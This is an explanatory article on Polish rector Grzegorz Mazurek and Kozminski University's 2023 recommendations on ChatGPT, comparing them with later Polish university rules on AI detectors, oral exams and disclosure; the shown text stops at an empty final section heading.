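# Grzegorz Mazurek on generative AI and the future of universities

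## Mazurek and Kozminski University before ChatGPT

Grzegorz Mazurek is a Polish professor of management and, since 2020, the rector (the head) of Kozminski University, a private business school in Warsaw. He studies digital transformation, or how organisations change when they take up digital technology. He was writing about the digital transformation of universities well before November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT is the best-known example of generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound, video or code in answer to a written request. It could write a passable student essay in seconds, and universities, including the one Mazurek ran, soon had to tell their staff and students what to do about it.

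### The university and its rector

Andrzej Koźmiński, an economist and sociologist, co-founded Kozminski University in 1993 and led it until 2011. It is named after his father, the economics professor Leon Koźmiński. The non-profit university has three colleges, for management, for finance and economics, and for law. According to the university's *Inauguration of the new 2021/2022 academic year* (2021), about 9,000 students began the academic year there in October 2021, including 2,500 who were starting bachelor's or master's courses.

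Much of the school's standing rests on accreditation, the approval of a school's quality by an outside body. The three accreditations that matter most to business schools are AACSB, which is American; EQUIS, which belongs to the European Foundation for Management Development (EFMD); and AMBA, which looks at MBA programmes in particular. Kozminski holds all three, and on its page of *Rector's speeches at the inauguration of the academic year* it counts itself among 120 universities in the world that do. Accreditors also look at how a university checks what students know and can do, so a school that can no longer tell who wrote its students' essays has a problem with its accreditors as well as in its classrooms.

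The Board of Trustees appoints the rector, adopts the university's mission, reviews the draft strategy, approves the accounts and sets the rules of financial management, according to Kozminski University's *University authorities*. Both of Mazurek's predecessors sit on the board, Witold Bielecki (rector from 2011 to 2020) as chairman and Koźmiński as a member. Mazurek was the only candidate for a second term. The university's Senate gave a favourable opinion, and on 25 March 2024 the trustees elected him unanimously for 2024–2028 (Kozminski University, 2024).

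The rector's own powers are less clear. PKO Bank Polski's profile *Grzegorz Mazurek*, published by a bank on whose supervisory board he sits, lists his responsibilities as the university's development strategy, financial stability, quality of education and research, and international relations. Krakow University of Economics' *Authorities* page describes a Polish rector's day-to-day work more specifically. The rector there handles every matter that the law or the university's statute does not reserve for another body, including drafting the strategy and acting as employer. This is only a rough guide to Mazurek's role, because Kozminski runs under a different statute, granted by its founder.

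Polish law leans towards strong rectors. In *University in the Light of the Act on Higher Education and Science*, published in Kozminski's own law journal, the legal scholar Anna Łabno (2018) objected that the 2018 reform put management in the hands of rectors and university boards and left faculties with very little power. If Łabno is right, a rector's opinion about technology carries more weight in Poland than it would where faculties decide for themselves. But not everything Kozminski publishes comes from its rector. The university has separate vice-rectors for academic quality and for innovation, and advice on teaching may well start with them.

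Mazurek studied at the Poznań University of Economics, spent two years at Tilburg University in the Netherlands on a scholarship, and received his doctorate from the Warsaw School of Economics in 2005. He joined Kozminski's marketing department that September and became a full professor in May 2020. From 2012 to 2020 he was vice-rector for international relations, responsible for foreign partnerships, international accreditation and the university's marketing. From 2016 to 2018 he also sat on the Digitalization Council, which advised Poland's minister of digital affairs. Perspektywy's *Grzegorz Mazurek*, a speaker's profile from his time as vice-rector, describes his interest as how digitisation changes organisations, especially in higher education.

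His outside posts give him influence over the rules other schools follow. He is a trustee of EFMD and its vice-president for Central and Eastern Europe. He sits on the EQUIS Accreditation Board, which decides whether schools receive EQUIS accreditation, and on the innovation committee of the European University Association. Since March 2025 he has also belonged to the team preparing a higher education strategy for Poland under the minister of science and higher education. According to Kozminski University, he also directs its MBA in digital transformation and artificial intelligence. He therefore has a professional stake in universities taking technology seriously, and his school sells courses on the subject. These interests are relevant when he recommends adaptation, though they don't make his arguments wrong.

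### What Mazurek wrote and said about technology

In 2019 Mazurek published two works whose titles begin with *Transformacja cyfrowa* ("digital transformation"), a book about marketing and a chapter about universities. The chapter appeared in a volume that the Conference of Rectors of Academic Schools in Poland published to mark thirty years of change in the country's higher education. Mazurek's *Transformacja cyfrowa* (2019), the chapter, opens by comparing information technology to a tsunami, an image for which he cites the book. He explains that he chose the word deliberately because these technologies permanently change old ways of working and often destroy them.

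He defines digital transformation primarily as organisational change, which buying software alone does not achieve. A university transforms itself when it moves from a hierarchy towards a network, bases decisions on centralised and standardised data, and improves the digital skills of all its staff, including lecturers. This view rests on Mazurek's argument that education, once a public good supplied only by universities, is becoming a service sold by many kinds of organisation. Students are impatient, comfortable with digital tools and less and less willing to accept teaching as a "transfer of knowledge" from the lectern.

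The claim about students is weaker than it sounds. It relies on the idea of "digital natives", a generation that supposedly learns differently because it grew up online. Education researchers had been disputing that idea for a decade, and Mazurek's own bibliography includes two articles about the dispute, one by Bennett and Maton and one by Jones and Czerniewicz.

Mazurek also predicts less change than the word "tsunami" suggests when he discusses particular technologies. Some people had expected massive open online courses (MOOCs), which anyone with a phone can follow, to empty lecture halls. He writes that, in an extreme scenario, free courses and free access to research could put universities and journals out of business, but he does not expect this to happen. Practice had shown that even a tool with great potential need not lead to such drastic change, and a mix of online and classroom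 teaching was spreading instead. He cites the consultancy IBIS Capital, which valued the world market for online education at $17 billion in 2018 and put universities' share at only 7%. Commercial providers had most of the rest, partly because the organisations buying courses wanted shorter ones than universities usually offer.

Mazurek reaches the same conclusion about virtual reality, which he considers an important supplement to teaching that will not destroy the existing model. One of his examples comes from Kozminski, where criminology students could walk through a simulated crime scene, examine the evidence and judge whether a given person had committed the murder. The examples show that universities were trying the technology, but not that students learned more from it.

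Mazurek had data on how universities adopt new tools from two surveys about social media. The first, in 2017, covered representatives of 50 Polish universities. Of these, 45 had been using social media for at least three years, mostly to reach students and applicants, and the respondents named academics and their attitude as the biggest barrier to more advanced use. The second, in 2018, asked 169 marketing academics. Only about half used social media at all, and the main reasons for not using it were privacy and lack of time. Yet 72% expected to be more active online within three years. Such slow adoption, even among marketing scholars, would help explain why Mazurek calls for staff to raise their digital skills quickly, even "radically". He concludes that any university's attempt to shelve its response to the technological revolution is doomed to fail.

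Mazurek says little about artificial intelligence here. He lists it among the emerging technologies, next to cloud computing and the internet of things, and mentions that managers will want research on it. He does not discuss essays or exams. His warning against standing still, made three years before ChatGPT, is thus about digital technology in general and is not a forecast. The expectation that a new tool will end up supplementing university teaching does carry over. It had held for online courses, but a MOOC competes with the lecture and does not affect students' own written work.

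Mazurek came closer to his later work on generative AI when he co-wrote a paper on chatbots. *In bot we trust* (Przegalinska, Ciechanowski and colleagues, 2019), published in *Business Horizons*, proposed a new way to measure chatbot performance. Mazurek was the last of five authors. The first, Aleksandra Przegalinska, is a philosopher who studies artificial intelligence and a vice-rector at Kozminski. Companies were using chatbots mainly for customer service and personalisation, and a company might judge one by how many queries it closes. Mazurek and his co-authors wanted to measure whether users trust the chatbot instead.

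Their method uses neuroscientific techniques, text mining and machine learning. The neuroscientific techniques record how people react during a conversation with a chatbot. Text mining, the automatic analysis of large amounts of writing, covers the messages. For this the team used its own system, Tribefinder, which is built around a machine-learning classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort material into categories. Machine learning also serves to combine the analysis. The main result is the method, along with the thesis that trust is central to a successful exchange between a person and a chatbot, and that its meaning shifts once deep learning (the technique behind modern AI) drives the conversation.

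Przegalinska and colleagues had customers in mind and wanted to help businesses build better bots. A student who hands in a chatbot's text raises a different question of trust, which is whether the teacher can trust the student. Still, Mazurek, who wrote the paper with four others, was among those who had thought about conversational software before it became famous.

As rector, Mazurek turned to broader themes. He took office during the coronavirus pandemic, and at his first inauguration of an academic year, in October 2020, he announced the motto "A new school for a new world". According to the university's report of the speech, *We must fight for universities and academic world, to be a lighthouse* (2020), he spoke of a change of generations, as the founders handed over the running of the school, and of universities as a foundation of social development. He explained the motto in different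 ways, none of which made it a promise about technology. In an undated sponsored article in Foreign Policy, *Putting Entrepreneurial Poland on the Business School Map*, he said the school is new because it keeps changing as reality changes. At the inauguration of 2022/23, the last before ChatGPT, he gave the motto a moral meaning, saying that the university had sided with young people who want a better economy and society, and that it showed this through ethical leadership, equality, tolerance and care for the environment.

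In his October 2021 speech, Mazurek named three megatrends in education and science: relations with the world around the university (chiefly business and society), digital transformation, and inclusive, responsible and sustainable development (Kozminski University, 2021). He played down digitalisation when he looked back on the pandemic, saying that digital tools had given the university "oxygen" but that for him it had been more a year of trust, support and responsibility.

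In his welcome address, he then told the new students that the university had to teach them to unlearn things, to look for answers rather than learn what the answer looks like, and to "doubt, question and look at information critically". Most rectors would agree, but it becomes hard to check whether a university has met this standard once a machine can supply both the answer and the critical remarks about it.

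### Generative AI and the student essay

ChatGPT runs on a language model. Developers make one by training a program on an enormous amount of text until it predicts well which word, or piece of a word, comes next. They then train it further on examples and ratings from people, so that it answers a request instead of just continuing it. The model writes by picking a likely next word, adding it to the text and repeating this until the answer is complete. This process doesn't check sentences against the facts, so the first version of ChatGPT could produce a fluent paragraph containing a false claim or an invented reference.

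The process usually produces new text, so plagiarism software, which looks for passages that match existing documents, finds little. The text is also fluent. Teachers had long treated clear, well-ordered prose as a sign that the writer understood the subject, which was a reasonable assumption about human writers.

Teachers cannot observe a student's thinking directly, so they assign essays, which are hard to write well without reading, choosing what matters, putting it in order and finding words for it. The finished essay serves as evidence that the student did this work. Students could always pay someone else to write it, but that took time and money and required an accomplice who might reveal the cheating. ChatGPT removed these obstacles all at once, so a good essay written at home is now much weaker evidence of the student's own work.

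Theses are exposed in a different way, because a student writes one over months, mostly unsupervised, and a degree may depend on it. But a supervisor normally sees drafts, and a student who has to defend the thesis in person must answer questions about it. Supervised written exams are safer from the software, but they test what a person can recall and put together in a couple of hours, which is a poor substitute for long independent research. A university that gives up essays to keep out ChatGPT therefore loses some of what it wanted to assess, including the habit of doubting and questioning that Mazurek had promised to teach.

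Not every use of the software is cheating. Academic integrity means honesty in study and research, which includes not presenting work as one's own when it isn't. The preamble to Poland's *Law on Higher Education and Science* (2018) makes every scientist responsible for the quality and reliability of research and for the education of the young. People keep that kind of responsibility whatever tools they use. But it is less clear what counts as a student's own work when the student asks ChatGPT to correct the grammar of a finished essay, suggest an outline, or draft the second half. A language teacher might object to the grammar correction, while an accounting teacher might not mind it.

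A business school also has a reason to allow such tools, because its graduates go to companies that will expect them to use them. Mazurek had argued since 2019 that universities must prepare students for a digital economy. A ban would protect the essay as evidence of learning but leave students less prepared for work. Free use would prepare them better but weaken that evidence, unless teachers changed their assignments. Kozminski's first published advice on the matter is dated 14 February 2023, eleven weeks after ChatGPT came out.

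## The 2023 recommendations on ChatGPT

### The early reaction of Polish universities

Barańska (2024), in *Idea kształcenia akademickiego w dobie AI* ("the idea of academic education in the age of AI"), writes that Kozminski was the first university in Poland to draw up guidelines on AI and that others followed. Wozniak (2024), in *Zasady korzystania z generatywnej SI*, an overview of the rules that Polish universities issued in 2023, also lists Kozminski first in chronological order. A group of Silesian universities and the research institute NASK followed in April, the Jagiellonian University in July, and the University of Warsaw only in December, a year after ChatGPT's release.

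Branicki's *Kulturowe aspekty upowszechniania systemów sztucznej inteligencji w instytucjach edukacyjnych* (2023), a study of the cultural side of AI's spread in education, divides the first responses to ChatGPT into defensive and adaptive ones. Branicki collected articles on ChatGPT and education that the daily Rzeczpospolita published online between December 2022 and May 2023. He labelled the passages on how teachers and institutions had responded and identified ten types of response. Defensive institutions see the software as a threat, and they ban it, start disciplinary proceedings, or run students' work through AI detectors. Adaptive institutions let teachers and students use it openly, doubt that detectors work, and change their exams, for example by returning to oral exams.

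Branicki's study covers one newspaper, and most of its cases are foreign, including the ban in Edinburgh, the disciplinary ruling in Uppsala and the suspicious school-leaving exams in Hamburg. His table of responses has very few Polish examples. One is Kozminski's recommendations, which he classes as "conditional acceptance" of AI. The others are passages dated 20 February 2023, the day Rzeczpospolita ran an op-ed by Mazurek and another professor, Wojciech Czakon. The study therefore can't show whether Polish universities in general were defensive or adaptive, since its Polish evidence comes almost entirely from Mazurek and his university.

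Branicki's label also fits only part of what Kozminski published. The university accepted ChatGPT on conditions but promoted detectors and random checks, and Branicki counts checking students' work with software as defensive. In April, DELab UW (2023), a research centre at the University of Warsaw, published a more consistently adaptive guide. The centre advised teachers to fit the tools to their discipline and the particular class, and titled one chapter "AI – an undetectable content generator".

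### The eight points

Kozminski's recommendations cover generators of text, images, sound and video. Before listing them, Kozminski University (2023) states the rule that matters most to students, that people must use generators honestly and transparently and accurately mark where a generator has helped. This is a form of disclosure, a student's or author's statement of which AI tools they used, where and for what, though Kozminski asks only about the "where". The eight points that follow are mostly about what lecturers should do.

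Lecturers should be open to digital tools, including ChatGPT. They can build them into assignments, group projects and classwork, so that students practise critical thinking and learn where the tools are useful in their studies and later at work. A lecturer could use an exercise Branicki describes, in which students generate a text on a topic and then look for weak points in its argument. Students can expect to encounter ChatGPT in some classes, but this doesn't give them a general right to use it, because the lecturer still sets the task.

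A separate point on research says lecturers should accept the tools while insisting that students work independently and are open about using them. Kozminski doesn't specify which stages of research this covers. A student working on a thesis could reasonably conclude that ChatGPT may help with finding literature, but would have less justification for letting it interpret the results.

Lecturers should also warn students that ChatGPT makes mistakes, gives biased results and can produce offensive material. The university adds that ChatGPT's answers can be hard to verify and that anyone who wants to use them in academic work must check them first, which makes students responsible for any errors they copy.

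The warning was justified. In 2024 Barańska asked the free version of ChatGPT for a short essay with references on why it is still worth going to university. She could find none of the four books in its bibliography. She asked for more bibliographic detail and got ISBNs, which didn't help. The chatbot's reply described the titles as fictional only when she asked which shops or libraries had the books.

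The point on diverse sources and data is one short sentence. In practice, a lecturer would ask students to read beyond the chatbot's answer, and a paper that relied on ChatGPT alone would be inadequate. This also protects against invented references, because students who read the books they cite know that those books exist.

Kozminski also recommended that lecturers choose exams and other forms of assessment that properly test students' knowledge, skills and competences, given what ChatGPT can do. It did not name any such forms. Mazurek and Czakon were more specific in their op-ed of 20 February. In a passage that Branicki quotes under that date, they recommended individual and group projects and oral exams wherever possible. This was their own opinion, and Kozminski did not include oral exams in its recommendations.

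Two points concern AI detectors. The university promotes their use on theses and other written assignments, and adds that it does not regard content generated by ChatGPT as a student's independent work. It also wants a mechanism for checking written work at random. A lecturer can run a class's essays through a detector, but for a random check to treat all students alike, the university has to draw the sample and choose the detector. A student who has done nothing suspicious may still be checked. Kozminski doesn't say what result would count against a student or how the student could contest it, and these are serious omissions if detectors make mistakes.

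Finally, the university wants to keep building a knowledge base about ChatGPT and similar tools, with a platform where people can share their experience. Lecturers would describe what had worked in their classes and how students had tried to misuse the tools. Students would benefit indirectly because their teachers would know the software better. Mazurek made almost the same proposal under his own name in the op-ed.

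### The February and June versions

The university's English-language site has two versions of the recommendations, dated 14 February and 12 June 2023. The eight points are in the same order in both, and most of the differences look like the work of two translators. For example, lecturers were to foster innovation in the February version, and the June version added that they should encourage an "experimental approach".

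Two differences could matter more. The February point on research begins with "Permission to use tools such as ChatGPT", which sounds like a rule, as if the university could have refused. In June the same point begins with "Using tools like ChatGPT" and reads like a suggestion. Kozminski University (2023) also addressed the June version to its lecturers in the heading, whereas the February heading names no one.

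The change of heading probably doesn't reflect a change of policy. The Polish recommendations that Wozniak quotes were already addressed to lecturers. Wozniak dates them to March 2023, which is slightly too late, since Branicki cites a Rzeczpospolita article about them from 28 February. The phrase "their own and their students' knowledge development" in the February heading also makes sense only if "they" are lecturers. Most likely, the June translator included words that the February translator had dropped. The word "permission" is harder to explain, because neither Wozniak nor Barańska quotes the Polish sentence on research.

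The advice on detectors is practically the same in both versions, although Rzeczpospolita had reported a false positive in April. A detector had marked an American student's own writing as machine-written, and the student narrowly escaped an accusation of cheating. If the June version was only a new translation, nobody at Kozminski may have reconsidered the advice. Still, the university was recommending detectors under a June date without warning that they could be wrong.

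Kozminski appears not to have published a separate text for students in 2023, so they had to work out their obligations from the advice to teachers and its introduction.

That advice had little legal weight. Kozminski called it recommendations, and neither version mentions a rector's order, a Senate resolution, the study regulations or any penalty. Some other universities were more formal. The University of Gdańsk issued its *Rekomendacje* (2023) as an annex to a rector's order, though the document still consists of recommendations, and the University of Warsaw's education council passed its guidelines as a resolution. At Kozminski, a lecturer who wanted to punish a student for hiding the use of ChatGPT would have needed some other rule, such as a general ban on passing off work as one's own.

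In October 2026 the science ministry told Rzeczpospolita, for *Czy student może korzystać z AI?* (2026), that it was not working on national guidelines for the use of AI by students and academic staff. The ministry cited the autonomy of universities, which are responsible for checking what their students have learned.

### Mazurek's reasons and Przegalinska's

Mazurek's statement is the same in substance in both versions. He gave two reasons for the university's approach. The first was that such tools are available, "will stay with us" and will change how people acquire information, among other things. The second was that the future belongs to those who can "responsibly use the achievements of technology and think critically". He added that the recommendations take account of the technology's benefits for students' skills and the need to respond to abuse.

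The first reason was a prediction that has held up. By October 2026, universities were telling the ministry that more and more students used AI to prepare their theses. Mazurek (2023) applied the same reasoning to bans in an article for Kozminski's law journal. He did not expect general bans, such as those in the public schools of New York and Seattle, to last long. He argued that law faculties, like educational institutions at every level from primary school to doctoral studies, had to find useful ways for students to work with AI tools.

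His second reason is harder to test, and it combines two abilities that don't always develop together, since a student can become quick at getting good answers from ChatGPT without learning to judge them. Mazurek's view gives a university reason to teach both, which is roughly the purpose of the point about classroom use. His statement doesn't specify how much of an essay the software may write. It also doesn't mention detectors or exams, so it gives no basis for crediting him personally with the university's advice on either.

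Przegalinska, then vice-rector for international cooperation, focused on conduct at the university rather than the world that graduates would enter, which Mazurek had talked about. She called the recommendations extremely important from an ethical point of view because they should help people use the tool in line with best practice and should also "define the boundaries".

By her standard, the document only partly succeeds. It draws one boundary at hidden use and another at presenting generated text as independent work. A large range of open, partial use falls between them, and it includes most of the difficult cases.

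### A term paper written with ChatGPT

Suppose a student on a marketing course has to write a 3,000-word term paper. She asks ChatGPT for an outline and keeps most of it. She has it draft two paragraphs, about 300 words in all, on the history of loyalty programmes, and writes the rest herself. In the finished paper she marks the two paragraphs and notes that the outline came from ChatGPT.

She has disclosed this, as the university requires, so her lecturer can't fairly accuse her of hiding anything. But Kozminski does not regard generated content as a student's independent work, even when the student declares it, so the lecturer shouldn't treat the 300 words in those two paragraphs as evidence of what she can do.

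The outline is harder to judge. ChatGPT generated it, so on a literal reading it isn't her independent work either, but she wrote nearly all the text that fills it, and lecturers often help students with structure. The generated outline matters more than the paragraphs if the course was meant to teach students to build an argument, but it may hardly matter if the course was meant to teach them about customer loyalty. Kozminski's recommendations don't distinguish between these cases, or cover the case where she rewrites the generated paragraphs until few of the original words remain.

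The lecturer also has to decide whether the student was allowed to have paragraphs drafted at all. The university favours both openness to the tools and independent work by students, so a lenient lecturer could cite the first and a strict one the second. Academics differ on this. In *Academic Teachers vs ChatGPT*, Skonieczny and Vendramin surveyed 272 academic teachers in Poland and Slovenia in early 2024, and needed three separate criteria to cover what the respondents considered dishonest use. The student would be best protected if the lecturer explained the limits to her before she started writing.

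When grading the paper, the lecturer could ignore the two paragraphs and mark the remaining 2,700 words, which might barely lower the student's grade unless the argument depended on the missing part. Another lecturer could ask her to rewrite them, or lower the mark for the whole paper. Failing her would be hard to justify from the recommendations alone, since under them only the generated "content", and not the whole paper, fails to count as independent work. The Poznań University of Economics went further in July 2023, warning that generated text could lead it to question a student's work and even the degree. Kozminski attached no such consequence, so any penalty would have to come from its other rules.

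A classmate who used ChatGPT in the same way and kept quiet would have broken the rule on marking, but he would get full credit for his two paragraphs unless somebody noticed. The open student is certain to lose some credit. The classmate's risk of being caught depends heavily on whether a detector can pick out 300 generated words in a paper of 3,000.

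## Detectors, exams and disclosure: the 2023 advice against later evidence and rules

### Kozminski's rules since 2023

As of December 2026, Kozminski does not appear to have published anything that replaces or extends its 2023 recommendations, so a student who hid ChatGPT text in a term paper would probably face the same rules as in 2023. The university seems to have no public rector's order on AI, no AI rules for theses, no list of licensed tools and no training requirement for lecturers.

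In November 2024, 21 months after Kozminski's first advice, 17 of 57 Polish universities had AI rules. (The 57 were the top 50 in a national ranking, which came to 54 with ties, plus three medical universities.) Anyone could read the rules at 15 of the 17, including Kozminski, and all 15 allowed the use of AI. The other two required a login. The remaining 40 universities had published nothing, but a university without published rules may still have rules that outsiders can't see, or a clause on AI in its study regulations.

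Two later Kozminski publications could have mentioned a new AI policy, but neither does. Kozminski University's *2025 Sharing Information on Progress (SIP) Report* (2025) lists a code of ethics, a gender equality plan and an accessibility strategy among its policies, but nothing on AI. This is only weak evidence that the university had no such policy, because the report is about sustainability and responsible management. In April 2026 Kozminski University (2026) publicised the views of Franjo Mlinaric, one of its professors, on the European Union's AI Act. Mlinaric argued that universities can strengthen their position with accreditors by treating AI governance as part of good management. The announcement contains no new rules for Kozminski's staff or students, although by his argument a visible policy would benefit the school.

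Like Kozminski, the Conference of Rectors of Academic Schools in Poland still relies on recommendations from 2023. Its spokesman cited them when Rzeczpospolita asked about AI in October 2026, adding that such rules need continual reflection as technology and law change.

### How far detectors can be trusted

Most AI detectors are themselves machine-learning programs, trained on texts by people and texts by language models. They score a new text for how machine-like it is, and someone has to choose the score above which a text counts as suspicious. Lowering that threshold catches more generated papers but also produces more false positives, in which honest students' work is flagged.

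The best detectors have become good at identifying machine-written text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one on a large collection of texts of various kinds and lengths. The best, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for machine writing or the reverse, and only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. The gap widened when Jabarian and Imas used a "humanizer", software that rewords machine-written text to look human. Pangram remained accurate, while GPTZero missed around half of the reworded texts.

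This is encouraging for a university that picks the right tool. But the texts were in English and each came entirely from a person or entirely from a model, so a Polish thesis with two generated paragraphs is harder to assess.

Polish authorities are more cautious. Universities check theses with a national anti-plagiarism system, JSA, which can now also flag passages that AI may have written. According to Rzeczpospolita, this detection is uncertain and doesn't settle whether a student broke the rules. The science ministry told the newspaper that no existing tool recognises AI text with complete certainty and that a person always makes the final decision. Warsaw University of Technology has nevertheless run every thesis through such a check since 2025.

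An invented example shows why a low false positive rate is not enough. Suppose students hand in 1,000 papers, and ChatGPT wrote 100 of them. A detector catches 80% of the ChatGPT papers and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It therefore flags 80 ChatGPT papers and 18 of the 900 that students wrote themselves, so almost one in five of the 98 flagged papers were the students' own work. The detector also misses 20 ChatGPT papers.

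The share of flagged papers that are honest depends on things a lecturer usually doesn't know. If ChatGPT wrote only 20 of the 1,000 papers, the same detector would flag 16 of them and about 20 honest ones, so most of the flagged papers would be honest. If the 100 students who used ChatGPT reworded its text a little, and the detector then caught only 40 of them, 18 of the 58 flagged papers, or nearly a third, would be honest. A false positive rate of 0.5% would cut the number of wrongly flagged papers from 18 to four or five. The choice of detector therefore matters a great deal, but Kozminski promoted detectors in 2023 without naming one or setting a maximum error rate.

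At universities that allow AI, even a perfect detector would flag students who broke no rule. Lipiński, in *Sztuczna inteligencja a prace dyplomowe*, reported for Radio Wrocław in 2026 that nearly 90% of students use AI tools while preparing their theses. If the real figure is close to that, the detector would flag a great many students who had permission and disclosed their use. At Kozminski, the question is whether the student marked the generated passage, so a lecturer has to compare the detector's result with the student's disclosure before drawing any conclusion from it.

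Paweł Pyrka, who is responsible for digital innovation in education at SWPS University, a private university, opposes rules based on detector scores. In *Ekspert o świetnej pracy pisemnej studenta*, an interview published in Rzeczpospolita on 23 October 2026, he said that tying a given percentage to a given verdict would make no sense, because detectors don't work as well as people imagine. He compared the contest between generators and detectors to the old one between cheats and exam supervisors. He also saw unfairness in the fact that students with more money can buy better tools and may get better text from them. Those students could presumably afford better humanizers too.

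### Random checks and what follows a flag

Kozminski's proposal to check written work at random is easier to defend than its general promotion of detectors. If lecturers check only papers that look suspicious, they may end up checking students they already distrust, or those whose prose is unexpectedly good. A random draw treats all students alike, and it can deter cheating with little effort because no student knows in advance which papers the university will check.

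If a university ran the same invented detector on one paper in ten, a student who handed in a generated paper would have an 8% chance of being flagged, which may seem worth the risk. Over ten generated papers, the chance of at least one flag would rise to about 57%, compared with about 2% for a student who wrote all ten honestly. These figures assume that the detector's errors are independent, which they may not be. For example, a student whose natural style resembles a chatbot's could be falsely flagged repeatedly.

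Other Polish universities have adopted similar checks. The University of Lodz's *Zasady korzystania z systemów AI w procesie kształcenia i dyplomowania w UŁ* ("rules for using AI systems in teaching and theses") allowed the university to run randomly chosen work through detectors. Vistula University (2024) issued a rector's order in June 2024 that also provides for random selection.

How well a check deters students depends on what happens after it flags their work, and here the universities differ widely. Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Recommendations for the use of generative artificial intelligence in the teaching process* allows a supervisor to run a thesis through a detector but not to use the result as proof. References to publications that don't exist may count as evidence, and the supervisor can then refuse to accept the thesis and ask the student to revise it. This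 distinction is sensible because anyone can verify whether a publication exists, while a student can hardly rebut a detector's percentage. Looking for false references will catch only careless students, though, since careful ones will check their references before handing in the thesis.

The University of Warsaw's faculty of political science and international studies is much stricter about exams. Under the university's *Resolution No. 11/2025 of the Teaching and Learning Council* (2025), a "justified suspicion" that a student used AI in an exam or a credited assignment leads to a failing grade, unless the course involves AI. If a detector's flag counted as justified suspicion, the 18 honest students in the example would fail.

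Under Adam Mickiewicz University's *Guidelines for the thesis preparation using generative AI*, a supervisor who suspects undisclosed use first asks the student to explain why, how and to what extent they used AI. An honest student who is wrongly flagged then faces only an awkward meeting, and a student's inability to explain the thesis is better evidence than any detector score. Adding this procedure to Kozminski's recommendations would remove most of the danger in their advice on detectors.

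### Checking what students know

Even a perfect detector would only identify who wrote a text, not whether a student who used AI with permission had understood the result. The Polish Accreditation Committee (PKA), the national body that assesses the quality of teaching, addressed this problem in a webinar in June 2026. PKA (2026) told universities that they could no longer assume a good text had a knowledgeable author, and that this change might be permanent.

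Both the committee and Pyrka speak of an "illusion of competence". A student who hands in a correct, substantial paper may sincerely believe that they have mastered the subject. Disclosure doesn't prevent this, because a student can disclose all their use of AI and still have learned nothing. Pyrka concluded in Rzeczpospolita that universities have to rethink how they verify students' knowledge and skills.

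That conclusion supports the 2023 recommendation to choose exams that properly test students, and gives even more support to the oral exams that Mazurek and Czakon recommended in their op-ed. It is also relevant to the university's accreditation in Poland. Janusz Uriasz, who chairs the accreditation committee, told Rzeczpospolita that the committee puts most weight on whether a university's own quality system can reliably establish what students have learned, whatever technology they use. The committee has no separate criteria for AI, but it looks at how universities react to new risks.

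The Warsaw political scientists are more specific than Kozminski about the alternatives. Where a course bars AI, the University of Warsaw's *Uchwala nr 29 w sprawie zasad korzystania na narzedzi SI* (2025) tells lecturers to consider oral exams, continuous assessment, a course-long project, or written work in a room without digital devices. Each makes AI impossible, difficult or pointless to use, although students could still use it unsupervised on a long project between classes.

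Oral exams also take a lot of staff time. Kozminski reported 8,000 students and 503 faculty and staff in 2025. Ten 15-minute oral exams a year for each student would take 20,000 hours, or about 40 hours per employee. The average for lecturers would be higher, because some of those employees presumably don't teach. Mazurek and Czakon's qualification, "wherever possible", is therefore important.

A quicker option would be to combine the two ideas by choosing papers at random and discussing each one briefly with the student. Ten minutes on one paper in ten would take about 17 hours for the 1,000 papers in the example. Students would still have a reason to understand what they hand in, and lecturers would not need to suspect anyone first. Some students do badly in conversation because of nerves, so a lecturer would need to treat a poor performance as a reason to ask more questions, not as proof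 of cheating.

For theses, the supervisor can do much of this work while the student is writing. Robert Olkiewicz, the rector of the University of Wrocław, said at the start of the academic year in October 2026 that the university verifies students' independence at several stages, and that the supervisor's work with the student comes first. A supervisor who has seen the argument develop over months hardly needs a detector. Supervision works less well as a check if the supervisor has too many students to read their drafts.

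### Disclosure and the limits of permitted help

Olkiewicz also said that using AI is no disgrace but hiding it is blameworthy, according to *Wrocław/ Rektor UWr* (2026), a report by the Polish science news service Nauka w Polsce. Kozminski's recommendations rest on the same principle. It is hard to maintain in practice when a student loses credit for disclosing AI use, as the marketing student in the earlier example did.

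SGH Warsaw School of Economics, where Mazurek took his doctorate, was the only one of the 15 universities with readable rules in November 2024 to ban generating text outright. SGH's *Excerpt from the principles of using AI* lets students use AI to brainstorm, find and summarise literature, proofread, write code and analyse data. They may not use it to write paragraphs, even as a first draft, or to expand their own text. They may use it for calculations, but not to describe or interpret the results.

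At SGH, the marketing student's two paragraphs would have broken the rules, and her outline probably would have too, since the school also bans generating the concept of an assignment or its essential elements. But she would have known this before she started, whereas at Kozminski she can disclose the same help and still not know how her lecturer will judge it.

SGH also asks for more documentation. Students must include a section on how and how much they used AI, and keep their prompts and the responses, except for brainstorming and text editing, in case a supervisor asks to see them. These records help an honest student who comes under suspicion, but a dishonest student can leave out the incriminating prompts, so SGH still depends on detectors, supervisors or conversations to enforce its ban.

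Poznań University of Economics and Business lets the limits on generative AI vary by course. Lecturers should say in the first class whether and how far students may use it. For a thesis, student and supervisor must agree on the scope before the writing starts, and the student then describes the use in the introduction. The university also recommends Microsoft's Copilot Chat because it doesn't use what people type to train the model. Kozminski's 2023 advice covers neither data protection nor the choice of tools.

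Poznań's model would fit Kozminski's approach better than the other model. A general ban on generated text would conflict with lecturers' openness to the tools, and it would make little sense in a class where students generate a text to criticise it. An agreement in the first class would preserve the lecturer's freedom and still protect the student.

Some universities have made such agreements easier with graded scales. The Warsaw political scientists require every syllabus to refer to one of five levels of permitted AI use. AGH University of Krakow has a similar scheme, which runs from no AI, through AI for editing only and several kinds of limited use, to unrestricted use. Paśko and Olech (2026), in *Structured Document Review Report*, consider it a novelty among the Polish documents they reviewed. By picking a level, a lecturer answers most of the questions about partial use that Kozminski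 leaves open.

The form of disclosure varies even more. Under the University of Gdańsk's *Objaśnienia dotyczące wypełnienia oświadczenia o samodzielnym przygotowaniu pracy dyplomowej w eUczelni*, students choose one of three declarations about their thesis: no AI, AI to a low degree, or AI to a high degree. The declaration is quick to complete but gives an examiner little information. Kozminski requires students to mark the places where a generator helped, which is more useful to an examiner but works badly when the help was an idea or an outline that runs through the whole paper. University of Lodz's *Diploma in the AI Era* requires students who generate new content both to cite the tool and to mention it at the beginning of their work, which covers help with specific passages as well as help that shaped the whole paper. SGH forbids citing AI as a source of information.

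### AI in class and student learning

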